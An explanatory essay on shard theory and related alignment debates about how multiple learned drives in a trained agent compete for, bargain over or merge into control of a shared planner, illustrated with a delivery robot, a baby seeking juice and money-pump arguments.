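# Competition among learned drives for control of a shared planner

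## What it means for several drives to share one planner

Some artificial agents learn by trial and error. A training process scores the results of the agent's actions and adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An agent that learns this way may end up with several drives. A drive is a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and pushes toward a particular kind of outcome. The agent may also have one general ability to plan, which any of its drives can use.

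Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, disagree about what happens when several drives share one planner. Some expect the drives to keep competing over each plan, some expect planning itself to merge them into a single goal, and others expect them to last as a coalition held together by bargains. Since 2022, most of the debate has taken place in essays and comment threads on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and writers use different terms.

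### From reward to drives

In an invented example, a small wheeled robot delivers parcels from a depot to addresses around a town. During training it gains reward each time it hands over a parcel and loses reward each time its battery runs flat. At first it moves mostly at random. Eventually it brings the right parcel to the right door and receives reward. The training process then reinforces, or strengthens, whatever computations inside the robot it credits with the success.

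In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner contrasts this picture with a more familiar one, in which reward encodes how good each situation is for the agent. In Turner's example, an agent gets reward for picking up trash, which strengthens its subroutines for recognising trash, seeking it out and putting it away. This need not make the agent pursue reward itself, and the delivery robot may have no internal representation of reward at all.

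Reinforcement also ties what the agent learns to particular circumstances. In the Alignment Forum's wiki entry on shard theory (a research programme on how training produces values, in which a drive is called a "shard"), Udell and Noosphere89 write that reinforced circuits become more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. The robot earns its delivery reward only with a parcel in its tray, so training strengthens computations that run when the tray is full and may do nothing when it is empty.

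The simplest product of this process is a heuristic, a learned rule that links a situation directly to an action without looking ahead. For example, a robot might learn to roll forward when there is a parcel in its tray and a door in front of it, or to turn toward the dock when its battery light is red. A robot with only the second rule will turn toward the dock even when roadworks block the street. In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis defines a heuristic as a function that takes in part of what the agent has inferred about the world and returns recommended actions.

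These heuristics start out with separate knowledge. In Ruthenis's example, a cat-detecting circuit encodes what cats look like and a mouse-detecting circuit encodes what mice look like. But the presence of a cat changes the odds of finding a mouse, so pooling the information gives better predictions, and Ruthenis expects training to favour an agent that pools it. The result is a world model, an internal representation of the agent's surroundings that it uses to predict what actions will lead to. Ruthenis treats this model as a graph, with a node for each thing the agent tracks and arrows showing which things affect others. The robot's graph would have nodes for its position, its battery charge, the parcel, the streets and the dock.

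Once a robot has a world model, a learned influence can attach to something represented in it, such as the battery's charge. The red-light rule links one signal to one movement, whereas a drive to keep the battery charged pushes toward a high charge by any means the world model predicts will work, including a dock that the robot has never visited.

Ruthenis calls such an aim a "contextual goal" and writes it as a pair $(x, x^*)$, where $x$ is a node in the world model and $x^*$ is its target value. Each aim also has an activation strength, which is how strongly the drive pushes at a given moment. It grows as $x$ moves away from $x^*$. For the robot's charging drive, $x$ is the battery level and $x^*$ is 100%, so the drive barely pushes at 95% and pushes hard at 10%. For the delivery drive, $x$ is the parcel's location and $x^*$ is the address on the label, and the drive is inactive when no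 parcel is aboard.

The border between a heuristic and a drive is blurry. Ruthenis wavers over whether a person's ability to fold blankets is an early form of a value or merely a skill, but eventually accepts that it is both, though too weak a value to have much influence.

### A planner that accepts any target

The planner is the general ability to take a stated target and search the world model for actions that reach it. In symbols close to those of Ruthenis, who calls it general-purpose search, it is a function

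$$P(M, T) \rightarrow a$$

where $M$ is the current state of the world model, $T$ is a list of nodes with the values they should take, and $a$ is the course of action that brings those nodes as near to those values as the agent can manage.

The planner searches over the model $M$, not the real town, so if the robot's map shows a bridge that the council has since closed, the planner will still route the robot over it. The target $T$ is an input, and nothing inside the planner ranks one target above another. The robot's route planner works equally well with "parcel at 14 Mill Lane" and with "robot at the dock".

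That is why one planner can serve every drive. A heuristic works in situations that resemble its training, so a robot relying on the red-light rule in an unfamiliar street is stuck until further training supplies a better rule. A charging drive can immediately get a route to the dock from any street on the map by giving the planner a target. The delivery drive gains just as much from the same planner, and neither drive needs its own map or search procedure. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist similarly describes human abilities as general tools that a person can use for many different goals.

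*Value Formation* describes three points at which a drive can act on the planner. The drive can shape the input by supplying the target or adding a condition to it, as when the charging drive sets "robot at the dock" as $T$. It can interfere with the search, so that the planner never examines any route that takes the battery below 5%. Or it can override the output, so that the robot brakes when the low-battery alarm sounds, whatever the plan. Ruthenis gives a human example of each. Pain forces a person to think only about how to stop it, fear makes them avoid thinking about certain plans, and an immediate threat makes them stagger backwards before they have a plan.

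### One robot, two errands

Suppose the robot has a parcel in its tray and 40% charge (all figures here are illustrative). It travels at 4 km an hour and each kilometre uses 6 percentage points of charge. The dock is 1 km to the south, and a full recharge takes an hour.

If the parcel's address is next door to the dock, the delivery and charging drives both favor going south, and one trip satisfies them. Neither drive needs any information about the other. Someone watching the robot couldn't tell that two drives were involved, or which of them was responsible for the trip.

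If the address is instead 2 km to the north, the robot has two feasible plans, both of which end with the parcel delivered and the robot charged. It can deliver first, reaching the door in half an hour with 28% charge left, and then travel 3 km back to the dock, arriving with 10%. Or it can charge first, which maintains a comfortable margin of charge throughout but delivers the parcel after two hours. The delivery drive favors the first plan, and the charging drive favors the second. The planner can work out either route in detail, but it has no basis of its own for choosing between them.

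### Bidding, bargaining and taking turns

Conflicts between drives have to be resolved somehow, and there are at least three ways for the drives to share control of the planner. The terms for these come from auctions and politics, but they describe how the drives influence the planner and don't imply that a drive has opinions like a person.

The drives may bid at the same time, where a bid is a drive's push for or against a candidate plan. The planner produces the candidates, every active drive bids on each of them, and an arbitration rule turns the competing bids into one plan or action. At 40% charge, the delivery drive's bid might outweigh the charging drive's and send the robot north, while at 32% the robot might go south instead. The rule can also select a compromise, such as a ten-minute top-up at the dock before the trip north, even though neither drive bids most strongly for that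 plan.

Activation strengths can be on different scales. In Ruthenis's example, one heuristic's strength ranges from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the first always loses to the second.

Calling something a bid also implies that it depends on context in a regular way. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* gives the example of an agent in a maze with one drive toward cheese and another toward the upper-right corner, where the bids depend on the distance from the cheese, or perhaps the time since the start. That description fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the function only lists the move the agent made in each situation, because such a list doesn't compress the agent's behavior.

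Unlike a bid, a bargain between drives also covers later choices. Suppose the robot's drives have a standing bargain under which it delivers first whenever it can still get back to the dock with 10% charge, and in return goes straight to the dock after any such trip. The robot reaches the northern address with 28% charge and hands over the parcel, and the customer puts another in its tray, addressed to a house two doors away. The delivery drive becomes active again, and under plain bidding it would bid for the new job and might well win. Under the bargain, the robot heads south to the dock. This requires something in the agent to represent what each drive gets from the bargain, and something to enforce the bargain after one drive has already had its share. An earlier version of the wiki entry *Shard Theory* allows for drives "sophisticated enough to be well-modeled as playing negotiation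 games with each other".

When drives take turns, one controls the planner alone until another displaces it, so their pushes are never combined. Suppose the delivery drive is in control when the robot sets off. The planner receives "parcel at the northern address" as its whole target and returns a route that ignores the dock's location. As the battery drains, the charging drive's activation strength climbs. A drive takes control when its activation strength exceeds that of the current one by a set margin, the switching threshold. If that happens at 34% charge, the robot is 1 km from the depot end of its route and 1 km short of the door, and it turns round with the parcel still in its tray.

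An agent could mix these arrangements. For instance, its drives might bid for the next turn, and the winner might then hold the planner for an hour.

### The wrapper-mind

All three arrangements contrast with an agent whose planner always serves one fixed goal. Such an agent is called a wrapper-mind, and *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes it as having a single final goal that nothing inside the agent ever alters. The outermost loop of its processing aims at that goal (or the agent behaves as if it did) and determines which abilities to use and when. Those abilities may pursue narrower aims. For example, a wrapper-mind that maximises paperclips could play chess well because it contains an excellent chess routine, since the goal of making paperclips doesn't specify where to move a bishop. The routine has no control over the outermost loop, so it cannot make the agent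 care about chess.

Suppose the delivery robot were a wrapper-mind with the goal of delivering as many parcels as possible over its working life. It would still visit the dock, since it can't deliver parcels with a dead battery, and on an ordinary day it might behave exactly like the robot with two drives. But if the depot closed for good and the robot could foresee that no more parcels would come, the wrapper-mind would have no reason to move, while the two-drive robot would still head for the dock at 15% charge.

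A wrapper-mind has a fixed goal, but that goal can be complicated. A robot that always maximised an unchanging formula with one term for parcels and another for battery charge would be a wrapper-mind too. nostalgebraist notes that the agent's preferences must be fixed but need not be consistent.

Bargaining among drives might also produce an agent that looks, from outside, as single-minded as any wrapper-mind. In the comments under a follow-up essay, nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022), the shard theorist Quintin Pope suggests that a human being who maximised expected utility would be following a joint policy negotiated among that person's many values. A commenter called interstice compares the two descriptions, as a negotiation among values and as a single maximiser, to the two ways of writing down classical physics, one in which each body follows Newton's laws from moment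 to moment and one in which the whole path minimises a single quantity.

### Where the accounts part

Four questions divide the people who write about this.

- Do trained networks have this structure? The delivery robot has two drives and one planner by stipulation. A real network is a very large collection of numbers with no labels on its parts, and it might contain only heuristics, or a separate bit of planning for each drive, or one goal from the start.
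- How do conflicts get settled? The same two drives, with the same activation strengths, can send the robot north under one arbitration rule and south under another.
- Can one drive come to dominate? Whichever drive steers the robot also affects which situations the robot meets, and so which drives receive further reinforcement. Dominance could also arrive through what Ruthenis calls value compilation, in which the planner works out what the agent's drives aim at and merges them into fewer, more general goals.
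- Is the resulting behaviour steady or erratic? One robot with these two drives might finish each errand before it starts the next. Another might turn back just short of the door, charge for five minutes, set out again, and turn back at the same lamp-post.

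## The view that drives bid for plans

The idea that drives bid for plans comes from shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out on the Alignment Forum in 2022. They wrote mainly about humans, on the grounds that humans are the only known general intelligence to have developed human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This produces a drive connected with friendship.

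The theory assumes that the cortex starts with more or less random wiring, learns to predict its own inputs, and learns from reward. Evolution supplies the reward circuitry and a few reflexes. It can wire in a reward for the taste of sugar, but Turner and Pope don't think it can wire in a desire for juice, because each brain learns the concept of juice for itself and stores it in a place that no gene could specify in advance.

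### The baby and the juice pouch

The main example is a baby who comes to want juice. When juice gets in the baby's mouth, the sugar triggers reward, and reinforcement strengthens whatever the brain was doing just before. After some repetition, the baby has a heuristic of grabbing and drinking juice that is in front of it. The heuristic does nothing when the juice is behind the baby.

Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict what it will see and feel, which gives it a rough model of the room. Suppose this model includes a juice pouch behind the baby, within reach but out of sight. The baby happens to turn round and sees the pouch, and the old heuristic then leads it to the juice. Since the turn came shortly before the reward, reinforcement strengthens turning too, specifically when the baby's model places juice behind it. After many repetitions, the baby turns round because of something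 it represents but can't currently see.

The baby next develops crude planning. It has already learned to predict the effects of its own movements, so a rule like "if this movement would bring a juice pouch into view, make it" requires only a small addition. Such rules lead to reward, so reinforcement strengthens them. The same happens with other drives, because the human reward system responds to much more than sugar. Together, these rules give the baby the beginnings of a planner.

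The juice drive can now act through the planner instead of triggering a movement directly. When active, it fires in ways that would, in the past, have made the baby more likely to carry out plans that led to juice. Turner and Pope call this bidding. The drive bids for plans that end in drinking juice, and perhaps against plans that don't.

Each step in this account slightly extends something that was already earning reward, which is the sort of change that trial-and-error learning can make, so nobody has to install a goal at any point. The process does rely on accidents, because reinforcement would have had nothing to strengthen if the baby had never happened to turn round.

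### Why the baby doesn't dither, and why it wants juice

Suppose the baby also has a drive toward friendly adults, and there is a juice pouch on its left and a smiling adult on its right. It might turn back and forth between them. Turner and Pope expect learning to remove most of this switching, because a baby that keeps turning gets neither the sugar nor the company. If it sticks with either plan, it gets at least one of them, and reinforcement then strengthens whatever made it stick. This pushes the planner to produce one coherent plan from several conflicting bids.

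That pressure is only as strong as the reward at stake. The baby loses almost no reward by glancing back quickly at the adult, and learning has few chances to correct a conflict that the baby rarely meets. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who summarised the theory in December 2022, uses the same two drives to illustrate the opposite point, that an agent made of several drives can flip-flop in ways that look irrational. Both points could be right if the flip-flopping mostly disappears in familiar situations but persists in unfamiliar ones.

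As with Turner's trash-collecting agent, the drive is toward juice rather than reward. Reinforcement strengthened the computations that detected juice, predicted it or moved the baby toward it, and a young baby has no concept of reward circuitry for a drive to attach to. Chan states the general claim a bit more cautiously, saying that most drives attach to concepts in the world model but some can still seek or avoid particular sensations.

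In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about alignment research, Pope says he thinks the brain also learns to assess its own thoughts, and that these assessments act as a kind of internal reward (Filan and Pope, 2023). But people don't aim at high assessments. Hardly anyone would want brain surgery that convinced them everything in the world was going well. In Pope's view, the assessments shape people's behaviour, but people value other things.

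Pope gives an example from machine learning, where researchers can train a small classifier to recognise positive sentiment in a language model's internal states. Nudging those states toward a higher score makes the model write more cheerfully. But the classifier in his example was trained on only 200 positive and negative examples, and he expects that a search for the internal state with the highest score would turn up nonsense. If drives are like this, they work well as nudges in familiar contexts but badly as quantities to maximise. A powerful planner that tried to maximise the strength of a bid would tend to find situations in which the bid was mistaken.

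Chan doubts that drives in more capable systems will stay attached to things like juice, because reinforcement learning selects for whatever earns more reward. In a narrow environment, juice pouches may predict sugar perfectly, but if half the pouches contain water, a drive toward pouches earns less reward than a drive toward sweetness. As the range of training tasks grows, fewer features correlate perfectly with reward, and Chan expects strategies that aim at reward itself to win out. One commenter replied that developers don't want their systems to chase reward, so they will pick training methods that avoid it. Chan answered that developers have to judge the results by some measure, and if they keep whatever does well on it, they are in effect selecting for reward and that measure combined.

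Chan's argument applies only to a system that has some representation of reward. The baby has none when its first drives form, so its case may be a poor guide to a language model that has already read about reinforcement learning when that training begins.

### A push that worked before

Chan divided shard theory into nine theses, and a later forum post, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, uses his list. The first three theses, which describe how the agent is built, are that agents are well modelled as made of drives, that drives mostly attach to concepts in the world model, and that active drives bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped.

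The last of these separates a drive from a subagent, a part of an agent that is itself modelled as having goals and choosing rationally. Suppose the baby's planner has tended to produce plans with juice in them whenever a memory of drinking juice came to mind. Reinforcement will then shape the juice drive to bring up that memory at useful moments. Now suppose that drawing the planner's attention to a nearby juice pouch would work even better, but has never happened. Chan sees no reason to expect the juice drive to do this more often than any other random thing. A subagent would search for ways to influence the planner and might well find this one.

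The baby can be inventive about getting juice even if its juice drive isn't inventive. The planner may come up with a route to the pouch that the baby has never tried, such as pulling the tablecloth. The drive contributes a habit, a way of influencing the planner that has worked before. A juice drive therefore wouldn't normally steer the baby away from experiences that might weaken its love of juice, since that would take foresight about the drive's own future. Chan's list includes the claim that some drives become more agent-like and take control, but that is a further claim about how drives develop.

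Pope points out that the habit can operate entirely on thoughts. In his example, a drive becomes active when a person notices that they are thinking rudely, and it pushes the next thought toward being less rude.

Turner and Pope say that drives are not full subagents. They estimate that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. In practice, the distinction is less clear. In the comments under Chan's summary, someone who had written an earlier series about subagents pointed out that some of the subagents it described also acted out of habit. If a person's anger keeps causing trouble, for example, reinforcement may favour a rule that blocks the anger by producing confusion instead. From outside, it can look as though a confusion subagent were scheming to suppress the anger. Chan accepted that this was close to shard theory, though he found it odd to call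 a habit an agent.

### Ruthenis's shared channel

Thane Ruthenis gives a more mechanical version in *Value Formation*, which begins before the agent has a planner, when it has only heuristics. Two heuristics may fire at once and recommend actions that spoil each other's results. Heuristics also duplicate work. If one detects adults and another depends on whether an adult is present, it is easier for the second to fire when the first does than to learn to recognise adults from scratch.

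Ruthenis thinks that adding a shared channel, on which every heuristic posts its activation strength, would deal with both problems. Some function of these strengths then determines which heuristics fire. The heuristics need no other coordination. Training doesn't push them to expose how they work or to use a common format for anything else, so each remains, in effect, a black box that broadcasts a number.

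The channel matters later, when training adds a planner that needs a target. Ruthenis assumes a training process that only ever makes small, immediate improvements. Letting the heuristics control the planner is one such improvement, because it keeps know-how that exists nowhere else in the agent. Ruthenis supposes that the heuristics already secure at least half of the available reward between them. The channel also already carries signals in a consistent format that the planner can use. Aiming the planner straight at reward wouldn't be an immediate improvement, because it would bypass the heuristics, and the agent may not yet represent reward at all.

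A heuristic can then steer the planner in three ways. Turner and Pope's term "bid" best fits setting a target, as when the juice drive sets "pouch in hand". A heuristic can also bias the search. For example, if the family dog once knocked the baby over, the fear left by that fall might keep the planner from ever considering the route past the dog's basket. The fear doesn't outbid anything, because the planner never produces a plan for it to bid against. There is also no bidding when the baby's hand touches a hot mug and pulls back, because the planner has already chosen. A weak drive could therefore prevail over a strong one by acting at a different point in the process, and comparing activation strengths wouldn't reveal this. Ruthenis regards the whole arrangement as a stage on the way to value compilation, in which the planner merges the drives' aims.

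### The missing rule

For all its detail about where drives come from, shard theory has little to say about the moment when their bids meet. Chan notes that it makes no specific claims about what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each drive has, or how the bids combine into an action. The simplest way to fill the gap would be a weighted sum,

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \sum_i w_i \, b_i(p)$$

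where $b_i(p)$ is drive $i$'s bid for plan $p$, $w_i$ is that drive's weight, and $p^*$ is the plan that the agent carries out. The theory doesn't specify the weights or the bids, or even that the rule is a sum.

This leaves a lot open. Suppose the baby's planner has produced three plans, with the following invented bids.

| Plan | Juice drive | Adult drive | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink the juice now | 6 | 0 | 6 |
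| Crawl to the adult | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Carry the pouch to the adult | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The view that drives bid for plans doesn't alone predict what the baby will do, because that also depends on how the bids are combined and how large they are. If the single strongest bid wins, the baby drinks the juice now. If the bids are added with equal weights, it carries the pouch to the adult. If the strongest bid wins but the adult drive's bids are all doubled, it leaves the juice and crawls to the adult.

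Ruthenis goes a little further. A drive's activation grows stronger with distance from its target, so the planner could choose the plan with the lowest expected total activation across drives. But Ruthenis admits to finding no general, compact account of how conflicts resolve. Only some goals can be partly achieved, and the trade-offs depend heavily on which kinds of goals are in conflict.

In his interview with Filan, Pope gives a reason to think that no exact rule for weighing drives is available to a real agent. Drives are active only in certain contexts, so to weigh them properly an agent would have to predict every context it will meet and consult the drives that each would activate. Pope suspects that the computation needed grows exponentially, and a wrong forecast would give the wrong weights anyway. This is a good argument against expecting a perfect weighting, but real agents must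 still use some imperfect one, and the argument doesn't show which one they use.

### Ngo's charge and Turner's answer

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, has the more basic complaint that shard theory is neither a theory nor a hypothesis. He thinks that, taken literally, it restates many machine learning researchers' default assumption that neural networks are sets of heuristics.

Fabien Roger makes a related objection by comparing the theory to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In Roger's simplified description, an encoder turns the situation into an internal representation, an action decoder proposes what to do, and a value head estimates how good the situation is. Learning in the baby looks much the same, except that a collection of drives replaces the value head. But the value head is a neural network, and Roger doubts that the description "a collection of drives" lets us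 predict anything that "a neural network" doesn't.

A commenter on *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* raised a similar question, asking what facts about trained agents the theory predicts. To connect drives to a network's internals, the post suggests finding the places in the network that are most active in each context and using them to predict what the agent will do. This assumes that a drive is most active where its bidding power is highest. Researchers could at least check these predictions, but a strongly active part of the network may simply be recognising cheese without influencing where the agent goes.

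Turner disputes the claim that he has only renamed the default view. He takes people who say "assume heuristics" to mean an ensemble of shallow statistical functions. He himself means heuristics that chain together and interlock until intelligence gradually emerges, and he strongly emphasizes the order in which they develop. The juice story supports him, because unconnected heuristics wouldn't make a baby turn around for juice it can't see.

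Ngo's other criticism is harder to answer. He complains that shard theorists are so eager to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they neglect the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of drives. He thinks a related idea, which he credits to Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, is useful here. Low-level heuristics combine into larger parts, which combine into still larger ones, with each level more goal-directed than the last. Ordinary moral feelings, such as concern for other people's welfare, might combine in this way into a thoroughgoing utilitarian subagent. Another commenter in the thread called the missing explanation a hole in the middle of the theory. The theory starts with rules as simple as "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with drives that negotiate with each other like rational agents, but it doesn't explain how such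 rules become such drives, so the problem of how heuristics turn into an agent arises again for each drive.

Turner agreed that the gap was substantial, though he thought it somewhat smaller than the commenter claimed. He said he had written about the question once in some detail and was still working on pseudocode for how an agent made of drives might plan while reflecting on itself. He said he had stopped publishing theory because he had burned out before getting past introductory material and felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across. Further theory had also come to seem less important because he hadn't empirically confirmed some of his basic suspicions, including that real systems develop multiple drives tied to particular situations. Turner says he later found evidence for that suspicion in a network trained to solve mazes.

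This was a major point to leave unconfirmed, since the rest of the theory depends on it. Even so, Ngo's charge is overstated if it means that the theory predicts nothing. Chan's account of bidding implies that a drive won't influence the planner in a way that has never worked before, even when it obviously would work, whereas a subagent model implies that it will. The juice story implies that a drive will keep pursuing juice even when juice no longer leads to reward. Roger's point also has a possible answer, because if values come in separate drives, it should be possible to disable one and leave the others working, which a value head doesn't guarantee. However, the theory can't yet predict how a given conflict will turn out.

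*What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* notes that early discussion of the theory was abstract almost by necessity, whereas many models now write out their reasoning before they act, which gives some imperfect insight into how they reach decisions. A researcher could look in that text for considerations that recur in some contexts and push toward the same kind of outcome. But text that weighs one desire against another, such as juice against company, is weak evidence that two separate drives produced it, since one system can write out both sides of an argument.

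### How much of it was new

A LessWrong reviewer of Turner and Pope's essay thought that most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Earlier writing had covered most of them, especially work on multi-agent models of mind and on predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by constantly predicting its inputs. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, for example, combines the two into a model of human motivation. The reviewer credited shard theory with bringing the ideas to a wide audience in alignment, but objected that its new vocabulary made the older research harder to find.

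Neuroscience has a close precedent for bidding. One commenter quoted a description of the lamprey, a parasitic fish, from Stephan Guyenet's book *The Hungry Brain*. Separate regions of the lamprey's brain specialise in behaviours such as tracking prey, fleeing predators and building a nest. Each region gathers information about the fish's surroundings and internal state and sends a bid to a structure called the striatum. By default, inhibitory signals suppress every behaviour. The strongest bid wins, and the brain lifts the inhibition on that behaviour alone. When a predator is near, for example, the bid for fleeing is much stronger than the bid for nest-building.

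The commenter took this as independent support for shard theory, and it does show that at least one kind of brain settles conflicts by something like bidding. The lamprey's brain also has a definite arbitration rule, which Turner and Pope leave out. But its regions bid for behaviours they carry out themselves. They don't share a planner that could find a new way to satisfy two of them at once, so the lamprey is closer to Ruthenis's heuristics before the planner develops than to the baby with its juice.

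The reviewer called most of the new parts of shard theory confused, including the claim that the genome has no access to human values. Another commenter had already objected that political attitudes are partly heritable. The reply was that mathematical ability seems to be heritable too, though evolution presumably didn't hard-code any mathematics. Genes might influence what people learn by changing the settings of the learning process or the way neurons first connect. This defends the claim, but "learned" then no longer means "independent of the genes".

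Chan had presented the two theories as rivals over whether complex drives such as disgust are innate. Steven Byrnes, whose own model of the brain combines a large learning system with a smaller hard-wired steering system, replied that disgust has at least three components. The reaction, including its facial expression and feeling, is hard-wired. The concept of disgust is part of the learned world model and varies between cultures. The thoughts and situations that trigger the reaction are also learned, although tastes and smells can trigger it without any learning.

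## The view that competition ends in a single goal

Ruthenis regards bidding between drives as a temporary stage that value compilation ends. An agent that can use its planner to find a route across a town can also use it to study itself. If the planner merges the drives completely, the agent becomes a wrapper-mind, with no separate drives left to compete.

### How a planner would merge drives

At first the planner has no information about what the drives aim at, because each drive broadcasts only an activation strength. Training could make the drives readable one at a time, which would take many small changes for each, or it could make the planner better at deducing what they do. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis guesses that the second route would be faster.

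The planner would then record when each drive becomes active, which drives tend to fire together or suppress each other, and what happens when one of them determines the plan. It doesn't have to wait for the right situation to come up, because it can test the drives on situations simulated in the world model. The delivery robot's planner could simulate the battery at 50%, 20% and 5%, with and without a parcel in the tray, and find that one drive responds only to the charge.

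The planner uses these records to infer a target for each drive, usually something the drive controls directly rather than the reward that shaped the drive. For example, training may have strengthened a chess heuristic because wins led to reward, but the heuristic itself refers only to pieces, positions and winning. Good chess algorithms look much the same whatever the player hopes to gain from a win. The planner therefore infers that the heuristic aims at winning chess games.

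Next the planner searches for drives that serve a common result. Suppose one drive keeps $x_1$ near its target $x_1^*$, another keeps $x_2$ near $x_2^*$, and together they keep a third variable $y$ near $y^*$. The planner infers that the purpose of both drives was to keep $y$ near $y^*$, and forms a new goal, $(y, y^*)$, with roughly their combined strength. For example, a robot might have one drive to keep its battery charged and another to keep its tyres inflated. Both keep it able to travel, so the planner merges them into the goal of being able to travel.

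After the merger, the planner no longer pursues the original targets. If the town opens a tram line that carries robots, the merged robot can let its battery run flat on board, which the charging drive would have resisted. In Ruthenis's human example, a woman who is averse to murder concludes that this is because she dislikes people dying. She might then be willing to kill a serial killer to save his future victims.

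Some drives are unrelated, such as Ruthenis's example of a person's taste in fruit and their opinion of the Oxford comma. The planner keeps such goals side by side, in case a larger world model later reveals a connection.

If two goals conflict, the planner trades them off according to their activation strengths. When they are directly opposed and one is always stronger, the weaker one loses. But if the stronger goal was formed by merging other goals, the planner can separate those goals and combine them differently. Ruthenis imagines a desire to smoke that came from wanting to relax under stress and wanting to feel cool. The planner could rebuild it as a desire to carry "a fabulous fidget toy", which wouldn't threaten the person's health.

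Repeating these steps should leave a much shorter list of more abstract goals. Ruthenis allows that the list may never shrink to one goal, but an agent that always weighed three remaining goals by the same formula would still be a wrapper-mind.

### Spiders in a different order

The result also depends on the order in which the planner merges drives. Ruthenis describes a person with three equally strong drives: to look at spiders, to learn about spider biology, and to flee when a spider is near. The person lives somewhere with few spiders but has internet access, so the first two drives are active every day and the third almost never is. The planner merges the first two into "I like spiders".

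The person then moves to a country full of spiders and is shocked to feel afraid of them. The planner might revise the goal to liking spiders from a distance, or it might suppress the fear, which now conflicts with an established liking whenever it is active. If all three drives had been equally active from the start, the fear would have offset the interest, and the person might have ended up finding spiders neat but unnerving.

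Order matters because merging drives can change the situations in which they bid, even though adding their strengths gives the same total in any order. Suppose each of the three drives has a strength of 1. The merged liking then has a strength of about 2 and outweighs the fear. But standing next to a spider never helped satisfy the drive to learn about spider biology, so without the merger that drive might not have bid when a spider appeared. The merger turned two narrow interests into a general liking that also applies in the garden shed, and discarded the information about where each interest used to apply.

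Ruthenis thinks that people can sometimes undo this merging and go back to their original urges if they realise they have become confused, but that learning makes this harder. A merged goal that guides behaviour for long enough is reinforced and becomes a drive itself, while the older drives weaken. Ruthenis describes a vain man who loved expensive cars and silk pillows as a child and later concluded that what he valued was status. He would now happily trade the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, though the trade would have made no sense to him as a child.

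In a network that has stopped learning, the original drives don't change. The merged goal is only a conclusion that the planner has reached, and the planner can go back over the reasoning that led to it. Ruthenis speculates that such an agent might arrive at the same goal regardless of the order in which it began merging the drives. However, more than one merged goal may fit the same set of drives, and a drive that interferes with the merging could skew the result.

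### A loop that costs 2 per cycle

Ruthenis first argues that the planner would merge the drives because an agent works against itself and can be exploited if control of its planner keeps passing from one drive to another. The usual example is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent when it makes them but together leave it poorer.

Suppose an agent starts with item A and 100 units of money. In one context, the active drive prefers item B, so the agent pays 1 unit to swap A for B. In another context, a different drive is active and prefers A, so the agent pays 1 unit to swap back. It now has A again but only 98 units. Each cycle costs 2 units, so the agent runs out of money after 50 cycles.

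A loop like this isn't always a mistake. A motorist who pays to have winter tyres fitted every autumn and summer tyres every spring also ends each year with the same tyres and less money, but has driven safely in the meantime, and that one fixed goal explains the whole pattern. The agent with A and B is wasting money only if keeping the same item would have satisfied its drives better. For instance, the money might have served both drives in other ways, while briefly holding the preferred item did little for either.

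Something also has to drive the agent around the cycle. A swindler would need to know both contexts, bring them about at will, and have the right offer ready each time. This is hard to do to a stranger, but easier to do to a program if the swindler can run copies of it and see what they accept. The contexts could also alternate on their own, as day and night do, with different traders profiting from each half of the cycle.

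Competing drives can often make an agent waste effort without a swindler taking its money. Turner gives the example of an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog drive makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does its job badly and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds than it could have had. This is a better argument for merging the drives into a single goal than the swindler argument, because it requires only that the drives interfere with each other.

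But there are less drastic remedies than a merger. If the loop is common in training, reinforcement can weaken whatever causes the second swap. If the planner can foresee the second context, it can decline the first swap. Ruthenis replies that the planner may predict its own haphazard behaviour but know no way to prevent it without doing worse overall. That is plausible for a planner that serves whichever drive is active, because it could hide B from the rival drive just as easily as it could decline the first swap. Yet a lasting bargain between the drives might also stop the loop while preserving both.

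Merging also takes effort. If it takes $C$ units and the agent expects to go round the loop $k$ times, merging is worthwhile only when $2k > C$, even if no other remedy takes less effort. An agent that will meet the loop three times shouldn't use 50 units of thought to remove it. The money pump gives an agent reason to remove inconsistencies that arise often and cause large losses, but the agent may be left with many others.

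### Slow decisions and unfamiliar places

Ruthenis's second reason is speed. An agent that had to check which of its contextual goals applied and resolve any contradictions before acting would take a long time to decide anything, and it could be attacked in the meantime. But only active drives bid, so the list of goals to check should be short in most situations. A single abstract goal may take even longer to apply, because the planner has to trace how each option affects some distant result.

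Ruthenis acknowledges elsewhere that goal-directed planning is slow and that simple learned rules often do just as well. For this reason, one commenter doubted that an agent could compete in a complicated environment by optimising its actions directly. Ruthenis answered that the planner can make the broad decisions, such as whether to make coffee, and leave the muscle movements to learned routines. This is a reasonable answer, but the same division of labour would also save time for an agent with ten goals.

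The better reason is that abstract goals still apply in unfamiliar situations, and training on varied tasks rewards the ability to handle these. For example, a preference utilitarian, who thinks satisfying preferences is what matters, could still make moral judgements in an alien civilisation, while someone who had only absorbed the norms of one small human culture would be at a loss.

A merged goal can also lead to mistakes in more situations. Suppose the robot's battery powers a refrigerated compartment as well as its wheels, and the planner overlooked this when it concluded that charging was for travel. The robot with the merged goal takes the tram, lets the battery run flat and spoils a delivery of fish. The original charging drive would have prevented this by keeping the battery charged, even though it represented nothing about fish.

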